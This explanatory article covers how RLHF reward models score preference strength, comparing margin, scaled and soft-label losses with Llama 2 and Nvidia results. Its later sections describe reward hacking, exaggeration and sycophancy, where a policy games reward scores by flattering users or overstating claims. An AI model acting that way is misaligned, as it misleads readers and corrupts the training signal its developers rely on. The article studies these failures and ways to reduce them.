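# Reward models that score the size of a preference, and the incentive to exaggerate

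## What does a reward model's score mean?

A reward model is a computer model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the kind of answer people chose gets a high score, and then use the scores to train a language model such as a chatbot. The detour has a practical reason. Nobody can write down a formula for a kind reply or a clear explanation, yet most people who read two explanations can say which is clearer. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and grows likelier to repeat whatever earned a high reward.)

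The score looks like a grade, and it is tempting to read it as one. It is closer to a chess rating.

### From choices to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the basic method on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that better matched a short description of the task. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do whatever raised the network's output. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied the method to a language model given many kinds of written instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still presents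 that recipe as canonical.

Developers first train a language model to answer questions by having it imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Two contractors favoured the same answer only about 73 percent of the time, so the labels contain considerable noise from the start.

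The developers build the reward model from a language model. They replace the last layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number, then fit the modified model to the preference pairs.

In the last step, the language model being trained, which the literature calls the policy, writes answers to another set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. No rater labels these answers, so an error in the reward model directly affects the policy's training. The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts at this stage.

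One brake is standard. The developers charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from, and subtract the charge from the score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy writes the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the charge is known as the KL penalty. Its weight, β, is a number the developers choose. Suppose they choose 0.1. An answer that the policy writes twenty times as often as the starting model did then carries a charge of about 0.3 points, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still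 use some version of this penalty. The charge comes in the same units as the score, so doubling every score has exactly the effect of halving β.

### From score gap to win probability

The rule that links scores to choices is older than computers that could write. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Take two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and call the difference between their scores the score gap, Δ = r(A) − r(B). Under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that a rater prefers A is

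P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here, that value is the probability that A beats B. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicted the labels. For a single pair, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

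| Score gap in favour of the preferred answer | Win probability | Loss | Fall in loss per extra point of gap, at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When two responses have the same score, the reward model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher is predicted to win about three comparisons in four, and one that scores 3 points higher about nineteen in twenty. Beyond that, the gap can keep growing, but the predicted win probability can rise by less than five percentage points.

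The scores have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the gaps between scores, the win probabilities or the loss, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that training on pairs determines whether one answer should outscore another for the same prompt, but not whether either is any good. A 3-point gap can separate two dreadful answers or two excellent ones. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged 0.

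The other property is that the scores have no ceiling. For a pair with one label, the loss always falls as the gap widens, though more and more slowly, as the last column of the table shows. The loss is lowest at a finite gap only when labels conflict. If 100 raters compared the same two answers and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, because any wider gap would raise the loss on the 27 dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other 73.

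That last example also shows what training recovers when it goes well, which is how often raters choose one response over another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this in general form. If some set of scores can reproduce the true choice frequencies, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss recovers those frequencies, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If no set of scores can, training finds the closest fit, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This can happen if raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A all at once, so the reward model will misstate at least one of the three comparisons however much data it has.

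### Reliable wins and important wins

So a large score gap means that one answer would beat the other nearly every time, not necessarily that it is much better. The "size" of a preference can mean either its reliability, which is how often raters prefer one answer, or its intensity, which is how much better that answer is.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), a study that asked raters what they would pay for the better answer, uses two examples to distinguish how often raters prefer an answer from how much better it is. In one, the answers are identical except that the worse one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, the better answer gives accurate health information and the worse one gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters will choose the better answer close to 100 percent of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements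 the same importance, even though correcting the medical advice might save the reader's life.

If raters press the wrong button one time in twenty, whatever is on the screen, both better answers win 95 percent of their comparisons, and both score gaps come out at about 3. Raising the medical stakes further would change neither gap, because the slips don't depend on the stakes. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for this kind of error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, since human error does not shrink to zero as the difference between two options becomes extreme.

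The gap between two answers' scores can also be small when the difference between them matters a lot. If one answer contains a wrong dosage that only a pharmacist would notice, ordinary raters split evenly and the gap is near zero, even though the error is grave. The gap is also near zero when half the raters love the jokes in an answer and the other half cannot stand them, though no rater is indifferent.

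The Bradley-Terry model is still reasonable for many pairs, because people do find it harder to choose between things that are nearly equal. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) builds its analysis on that assumption. If two summaries differ only in how many of the main points they include, the fuller one will probably win more often the more points it adds. How consistently people prefer it is then a fair guide to how strongly they prefer it. Consistency is no longer a fair guide when people can easily see a difference that matters little, or have trouble seeing one that is important.

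Developers seldom observe even how reliably raters prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for any two answers, which isn't enough to show how often raters would make the same choice again. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs, and the estimate is weakest where the gap between the answers is widest. In the bound that Sun and colleagues derive, the possible error in an estimated gap grows roughly as 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the win probability. This is about five times as large at 95 percent as at an even split, and about twenty-five times as large at 99 percent.

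Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any stretching of the scores that preserves the order works equally well. This is true for a system that writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, but not for training under a KL penalty. Such training trades off the score against the penalty, so an answer that leads by 3 points justifies a larger departure from the starting model than one that leads by 1. The size of the gap therefore affects what the policy learns, whether or not that size means anything.

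Raters are often asked to grade how much better one response is than the other, which is called the preference strength. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, running from "A is far better" to "B is far better" with no option for a tie. He also notes that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, although some training losses do use the preference strength.

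### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A policy can raise its score without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early in training, higher-scoring answers are usually better. As training continues, the policy moves toward kinds of answer that were rare among the preference pairs, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and surface features such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting begin to dominate the score. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then declines. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on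 each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and checked its progress with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer showed up on the second.

Exaggeration is a form of reward hacking. Here it means pushing a feature that raters like, such as length, certainty, emphasis or the size of a claim, past the point where it helps the reader. Suppose a programmer asks whether a change will speed up a database query. The accurate answer may be "Probably a little, if the table is large," but a rater who can't run the query could easily prefer the exaggerated answer, "Yes, this will dramatically improve performance." The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

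Whether an answer is exaggerated depends on the reader, so a long answer is not exaggerated if the question needed the length, and a confident answer is appropriate when the evidence is strong. Raters who favour more detail or a firmer tone may be right about the answers they compared, but the reward model can go wrong when it extrapolates from their choices. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, a rater's choice between two answers does not determine how the same rater would compare two longer ones. If raters preferred 200-word answers to 100-word ones, the reward model may well score an 800-word answer higher still, even though no rater has expressed that preference.

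Both the policy and the raters can have an incentive to exaggerate. The policy has one when bolder or longer answers earn higher scores. This requires no intent, because training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Raters have one when training gives more weight to "much better" than to "slightly better", because a rater who cares how the model turns out gains influence by overstating a mild preference.

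## How is the size of a preference written into training?

A rater gains nothing by overstating a preference unless the training procedure uses the stated strength. The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which answer won, so a pair marked "much better" counts the same as a pair marked "slightly better". Developers who want strength to count have to change the loss or the label. Some of these changes only give strong preferences more weight in training, while others also train the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores.

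### Asking raters how much better

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected ratings of preference strength for the chat models it released that year. A rater wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, and had to choose one answer. The rater then marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen batches. As the models improved, both answers were more often good, so the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" fell.

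Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used three grades of strength instead of four. Raters could mark either answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, which the team recorded as a strength of 1, 2 or 3. The team offered no option for a tie because it wanted raters to look harder at small differences. A separate option covered pairs in which both answers were too bad to be worth comparing. Three to five raters graded most pairs, and the team merged their grades into one whole number per pair. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

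The written guidelines tell raters to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, or when only one follows the instructions. "Slightly better" is for matters of taste and small differences in clarity, and a rater who sees no other difference should prefer the shorter answer. In one of the guidelines' examples of "much better", the user wanted list items marked with lower-case letters, and the losing answer used capitals. It also got some facts about respiration wrong, but the explanation mentions the capitals first.

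A grade of 3 can therefore reflect either a formatting slip or a serious factual error. The grades are ordinal labels, which put preferences in order, and the guidelines don't make a 3 three times as large as a 1. But a formula that uses the grade treats it as a cardinal label, an amount that can be added and multiplied.

### The formulas

As before, let Δ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and let m be the number that represents preference strength. The plain loss is −log σ(Δ).

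**Margin loss.** Touvron and colleagues subtracted m from the gap:

−log σ(Δ − m)

The margin, m, is meant to teach the reward model to score two answers further apart when raters found them more different. A developer who has a separate rating for each answer can use the difference between the ratings as m. Lambert gives the example of ratings of 5 and 2, which make a margin of 3.

**Scaled loss.** Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm:

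−m · log σ(Δ)

This has the same effect as including the pair m times in the training data. A "much better" pair counts three times, but the formula doesn't specify how large the gap between the two responses' scores should be.

Papers don't always use the two names consistently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" that is a scaled loss, because m multiplies the loss. Its weights of 1, 3 and 10 come from INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model. INF-ORM's developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one.

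**Soft labels.** Another option is to leave the strength out of the loss and turn it into a probability p that the preferred answer wins:

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible soft labels for four grades of preference. The formula is the ordinary loss for a group of raters when a fraction p of them chose the preferred answer. It is lowest when the reward gap Δ equals log(p / (1 − p)), which gives gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 for those four labels. The drawback is that soft labels treat the strength of a preference as if it were its reliability. If every rater calls an answer slightly better, a label of 0.65 trains the reward model as though 35% of them had disagreed.

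**Regression on ratings.** The last method drops the comparison. Raters grade each answer separately, and the developers fit the scores to the grades by squared error:

(r(A) − a)² + (r(B) − b)²

Here a and b are the ratings of the two answers. HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built on, already had ratings of this kind, with helpfulness rated from 0 to 4. The strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness had a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases. Training a regression model on helpfulness alone would push it toward giving those answers equal scores.

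*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that margins, weights and soft labels are improvised. The plain loss follows from an assumption about how people choose, but no comparable assumption about how people grade leads to a margin or weight of 3. The paper recommends ordinal regression, which learns such quantities from the data. The objection is mathematically sound, and the choice of numbers matters.

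### The same pair under each loss

Suppose a rater marked a pair "much better", so m is 3, and the reward model already scores the preferred answer 3 points higher. The model then predicts a 95 percent chance that the preferred answer wins. We can compare the losses by how strongly each would still change the 3-point lead.

The gradient here is the amount by which the loss would fall for each extra point of gap. For the plain loss it is 1 − σ(Δ), which shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a form of hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model hasn't yet separated. The gradient is 1 − σ(Δ − m) for the margin loss and m · (1 − σ(Δ)) for the scaled loss. In the table, a negative number means that training narrows the gap.

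| Loss | Loss at a gap of 3 | Push at a gap of 3 | Push at a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.007 |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 | 0.199 | −0.003 | −0.048 |
| Regression, ratings 4 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

(The regression row assumes scores of 4 and 1 at a gap of 3, and 5.5 and −0.5 at a gap of 6.)

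With a margin of 3, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores even after the gap reaches 3. The margin loss is the plain loss shifted by three points, so at a gap of 3 it pushes as hard as the plain loss does when the scores are equal. That is more than ten times as hard as the plain loss pushes at a gap of 3, even though the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. The gap has to reach 6 before the push falls to the level that the plain loss had at 3.

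The scaled loss pushes three times as hard as the plain loss at every gap, and its push fades at the same rate. At wide gaps, a weight of w has nearly the same effect as a margin of log w. A weight of 3 acts like a margin of about 1.1, and matching a margin of 3 would take a weight of about 20. The scaled loss has a weaker push here mainly because its weight is small. With the INF-ORM weight of 10, the push at a gap of 3 would be 0.47, almost as strong as under the margin loss.

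Like the plain loss, the margin and scaled losses keep falling as the score gap widens for a pair with a single label. Only conflicting labels or ending training early can limit the gap. Wang and colleagues went through their comparison data only once because a second pass led to overfitting. Soft labels and regression set a target for the gap, so training narrows the gap when it exceeds the target.

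When raters disagree, the margin loss also changes what a score means. Suppose 95 raters prefer A, 5 prefer B, and all 100 say "much better". The plain and scaled losses both produce a score gap of 2.9, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to the correct 95 percent chance of A winning. The margin loss produces a gap of 5.9, which corresponds to 99.7 percent. A reward model trained with margins therefore overstates the better answer's chance of winning, unless its developers correct for the margin when they read the scores.

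The scaled loss changes the meaning in another way. Suppose 60 raters call A slightly better and 40 call B much better. The plain loss gives every label equal weight and puts A ahead by 0.41. The scaled loss gives each "much better" label three times the weight of a "slightly better" one and puts B ahead by 0.69. The margin loss leaves A ahead by 0.40, because under that loss a single label can't push with a force above 1, however large its margin. Under the scaled loss the limit is m. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair, but the same thing can happen across many similar pairs that the reward model fails to tell apart. The scaled loss therefore lets an intense minority outvote a mild majority more readily than the margin loss does, which is good if the grades are honest and comparable from one rater to the next.

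Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss for a different reason. They argue that the margin loss can drive a reward model away from correct predictions, while the scaled loss applies its heaviest penalties only to real mistakes. They calculated both losses for eight combinations of gap and strength. On a "much better" pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. When the reward model gets such a pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

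The second half of that argument is stronger than the first. The margin loss correctly pushes the scores in a pair further apart, so any harm must be indirect. Because the same weights produce every score, training the model to widen gaps between answers it already ranks correctly can take away from learning to rank the close ones.

They add that the scaled loss should be less affected by mistaken labels, since raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, which have the smallest weight. Touvron and colleagues did find that raters agreed more often when the answers were clearly different. Still, the benefit depends on raters using "much better" sparingly.

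### Llama 2's margins

Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The small set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest, and the large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. They measured accuracy as the percentage of held-out pairs in which the reward model scored the rater's chosen answer higher.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
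|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Adding a margin raised average accuracy by only about half a point, with most of the improvement on the clearest pairs. Tripling the margins raised accuracy on those pairs by another 0.3 points but lowered it by 0.7 points on the near-ties, where the reward model was already not far above chance. Touvron and colleagues thought the clear pairs mattered most for improving the chat model, so the larger margins are a reasonable trade if accuracy is the only concern.

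Accuracy only measures which answer scored higher, so it can't be the only concern. The team also plotted the distribution of scores and found that the margin led the reward model to give "more extreme scores", which formed a "binary split pattern". The larger margins made the split more pronounced. This is to be expected, since a loss whose gradient is still large at a gap of 3 will move clear winners and clear losers further apart.

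The team gave this as a reason to work on calibration, noting that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. If the margin simply doubled every score, developers could undo the effect by doubling the weight of the KL penalty. No single weight can reverse a split into two clusters. The policy would get large rewards for moving from the low cluster to the high one, and comparatively little for improving within a cluster. None of this is evidence that margins made Llama 2 write bolder answers, because the plot shows only the reward model's scores, and any exaggeration is inferred from them.

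### Nvidia's comparison of losses

Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training reward models on the same preference pairs with the plain, margin and scaled losses. They started each model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. RewardBench also measures accuracy, averaged over four categories. One of these, "chat-hard", pairs good answers with great ones.

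| Training method | Overall | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The scaled loss beat the other two Bradley-Terry losses by 1.2 points overall, but the plain loss did best on reasoning. The margin loss did worst on chat-hard. This fits Llama 2's result that large margins reduce accuracy on close comparisons, though a difference of 1.8 points between two training runs is weak evidence.

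When the team started from the regression model instead of the chat model, all three losses produced higher scores, of 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Only the scaled loss beat the regression model's own score of 93.0.

The paper concludes that the format of the data matters less than making full use of the strength it records. Its own table doesn't fully support this, because the margin loss also uses the strength but scored about the same as the loss that ignores it. It seems safer to conclude only that, on this dataset, weighting the pairs by strength worked better than using strength to shift the reward gap.

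The selection procedure is another reason for caution. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, saved up to four versions of the reward model from each run, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. Each reported score is therefore the best of up to twelve on that same test. This inflates all the scores somewhat and makes a gap of about one point weaker evidence of a real difference between losses.

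The paper also suggests how far scores can drift without a margin. Its best reward model, which combined the regression start with the scaled loss and a final extrapolation step, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A score of −15 was as likely to belong to a chosen answer as to a rejected one. The extrapolation may account for part of the spread. Regression scores typically stay within the ratings' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer.

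The choice of loss made little difference to the score or length of a trained policy's answers in the nearest thing to a test, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues built plain, margin and scaled versions of it. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model acts as judge, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainty of two to three points either way. Their answers to another set of test questions averaged 1,502, 1,497 and 1,515 characters.

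That is mildly reassuring about length, but it leaves open the harder question of whether a policy would find answers that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it can't search for such answers. For reinforcement learning, the team used its best scaled-loss reward model but didn't compare it with otherwise identical reward models trained on the plain and margin losses.

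### What became of the margin

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had kept the Llama 2 training objective but removed the margin term because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The report doesn't link the decision to extreme scores.

More data might make a margin redundant for at least two reasons. With enough comparisons, the reward model can learn from the labels alone that raters nearly always reject a certain kind of answer, and it will score such answers much lower. Near-ties may also have played a part. Llama 2's scheme gave the weakest grade a margin of 0, so the margin affected a shrinking share of the data as better models produced more near-ties.

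Llama 3 still used preference strength, but to choose which comparisons to train on rather than to widen the gap between scores. Raters sorted their preferences into four levels, and the developers trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". This amounts to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Llama 3's training also did not depend much on the size of the gaps between reward scores. Its developers typically had the model write 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, used the reward model to pick the best one, and trained on the winners. They then applied DPO. Picking the best answer depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a margin could affect that step only by changing the ranking. Meta's decision to drop the margin is good evidence that margins add little accuracy at scale, but it does not show how a margin would affect a policy trained to maximize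 the numerical reward.

Newer proposals aim to fit the margin to each pair of answers instead of assigning one number to each grade. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a reward model should capture the distance between two answers as well as their order, and that ignoring distance can lead to overfitting on noisy data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers the margin from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, so raters don't have to put a number on either.

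Most published work still uses the plain loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for reward models trained on pairs. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his textbook that using preference strength has improved some models but has not become standard. Exceptions such as the 10, 3, 1 weighting still appear in research papers.

It is harder to tell how closed laboratories use the size of a preference in training. The eight-point scale from the early work on Claude shows that Anthropic asked raters how strong their preferences were, but not how the loss used their answers. The developers could have used the grades as margins, as weights or as a filter, or discarded them, and each choice would have given raters a different incentive when choosing a grade.

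## Why would scoring the size of a win reward exaggeration?

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so a policy can raise its reward by winning more comparisons or by winning some by a larger margin. A lead of 5 points counts five times as much as a lead of 1, even though it only raises the win rate from 73 to 99 percent. Training can therefore favour a bold style that wins by a lot and loses narrowly over a plain style that wins more often.

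### Two styles of answer

Imagine a policy that can write in either style, and compare both with the same ordinary answer.

| | Plain style | Bold style |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap over the comparison answer | +1 on every prompt | +5 on half the prompts, −1 on the other half |
| Mean score gap | 1 | 2 |
| Win probability | 73% on every prompt | 99% on half the prompts, 27% on the other half |
| Mean win probability | 0.73 | 0.63 |

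The bold style earns twice the reward even though it loses more comparisons. Moving from +1 to +5 raises the score by 4 points but the win probability by only 26 percentage points, while moving from +1 to −1 lowers the score by 2 points and the win probability by 46 percentage points.

The right measure depends on what a score gap means. If +5 stood for five times the benefit of +1, readers would be better off with the bold style, and calling it exaggeration would be odd. But scores fitted to wins and losses reflect how reliably a response wins. By that standard, the bold style gives up a solid lead on half the prompts to make already likely wins nearly certain on the other half.

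The example also depends on the bold style's failures being mild. If its bad half scored −3, the two styles would tie with a mean of 1, and any lower score would put the plain style ahead. Heavy losses lower the mean score as steeply as heavy wins raise it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that one kind of answer can win nearly every comparison and still have the lower mean score, because it occasionally loses by an enormous gap. So exaggeration raises the mean score when the people it fails to impress only mildly dislike it. A wild claim should lose badly when raters can check it, but it may lose narrowly, or not at all, when they can't.

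The table also assumes that the policy uses the same style everywhere. A policy that had learned which prompts suit boldness would be bold on those and plain on the others, and would average a score of 3 and a win probability of 0.86. That is the best choice under either measure, because the logistic function never changes which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The measures disagree only when the policy has to use one style for both kinds of prompt. Language models do carry habits of tone from one prompt to the next, so the assumption is reasonable, but it becomes less reasonable as models get better at fitting their tone to the question.

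### How far training moves the policy

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of a higher score. The best policy under the penalty has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the training objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals

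β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that economists already know this problem from logit models of choice, where β sets how strongly choices concentrate on the best option.

So training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β). When β is 1, a 1-point lead multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a 5-point lead multiplies them by 148.

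Suppose we train a policy from a model that uses the two styles equally often, and the policy has to keep one mix of styles for all prompts. The bold style scores 1 point higher on average, so the best mix is 73 percent bold at β = 1 and more than 99.99 percent bold at β = 0.1. If the developers rewarded win probability instead, the bold share would be 47.5 percent at β = 1 and 27 percent at β = 0.1.

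Most features of an answer come in degrees. Let f be such a feature, and suppose that across the starting model's answers to a prompt it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². Suppose also that the score is w · f plus a remainder unrelated to f, so w is the weight that the reward model puts on the feature. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(wf/β) changes its exponent to

−(f − μ)² / 2s² + wf/β = −(f − μ − ws²/β)² / 2s² + a constant

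which describes the same bell curve in a new place. The average of the feature has moved by

w · s² / β

Take length, with made-up numbers. The starting model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.2 points per 100 words, so w is 0.002. That is a slight bias. Between two otherwise equal answers, one that is 100 words longer would win 55 percent of the time, which nobody would notice by reading through the data. With β at 0.1, the average moves by 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 50 words, so the policy's answers become 25 percent longer. It gains 0.1 points of score from the extra words and pays 0.05 in KL penalty. (Researchers have measured real growth in length under RLHF.)

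The variance in the formula matters as much as the weight. Suppose a reward model gave accuracy and boldness of tone the same weight per unit, and the starting model's answers had three times the standard deviation in tone that they had in accuracy. The variance in tone would be nine times as large, so training would shift tone nine times as far. Exaggeration therefore has to be something the starting model's answers already vary in. A model can put "dramatically" into almost any sentence, and many of its answers already do this before training. Becoming more accurate may take knowledge that the model doesn't have. In that case, its answers hardly vary in accuracy, and the KL penalty keeps training from shifting accuracy far.

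### The covariance condition

Features needn't follow a bell curve for this to work. Shapira and colleagues derive a general version in their study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. For any bounded feature g of an answer, the best policy's average differs from the starting model's by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers to the prompt. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight; the formulas here keep β as the weight.) When the penalty is heavy, the difference is close to Cov(g, r) / β. In the bell-curve case the covariance between feature and score is w · s², which gives the drift formula again.

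For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature. This is 0.25 when half the answers have it and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. So if the starting model almost never goes along with a user's mistake, training amplifies that behavior very little.

The exponential in the exact formula gives extra weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose plain answers always score 1, while bold answers score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for a lower average of 0.5. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and training can reweight each answer separately, the share of bold answers falls to 49 percent at β = 4. At β = 1 it rises to 85 percent, and nearly all of those bold answers score 5. Shapira and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that changing the strength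 of the penalty can reverse the drift. Developers who check only average scores could miss this.

The paper also tests whether real reward models meet the condition. The researchers used prompts in which the user leans toward a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The answers supporting the user's view had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

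Next they drew N answers per prompt from a different language model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the share of sycophantic picks rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original.

This is good evidence that a feature spreads when it goes with high scores. It is weaker evidence about the size of a win, because picking the best of N answers uses only their ranking. The experiment also has a confound relevant to exaggeration. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, one of which told the model not to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, so the agreeing answers may also have been more assertive. The paper acknowledges that reward models may favour assertiveness or a lack of hedging for its own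 sake. The experiment also didn't control for length.

Shapira and colleagues propose to remove the drift by charging for it. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developers would subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with the user, where

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. The paper proves that this produces the policy closest to the ordinarily trained one, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did.

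The researchers didn't train a policy with this correction. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when picking the best of several answers. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an unreliable one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Exaggeration would be harder to correct this way because, unlike agreeing with a falsehood, length and confidence are only sometimes faults. Holding them at the starting model's level would also prevent longer or more confident answers when readers need them.

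### What the argument needs

The drift formula applies to any score, regardless of how the reward model arrived at it. Recording the *size* of preferences makes the drift worse only if bold answers are more common among strong wins than among weak ones.

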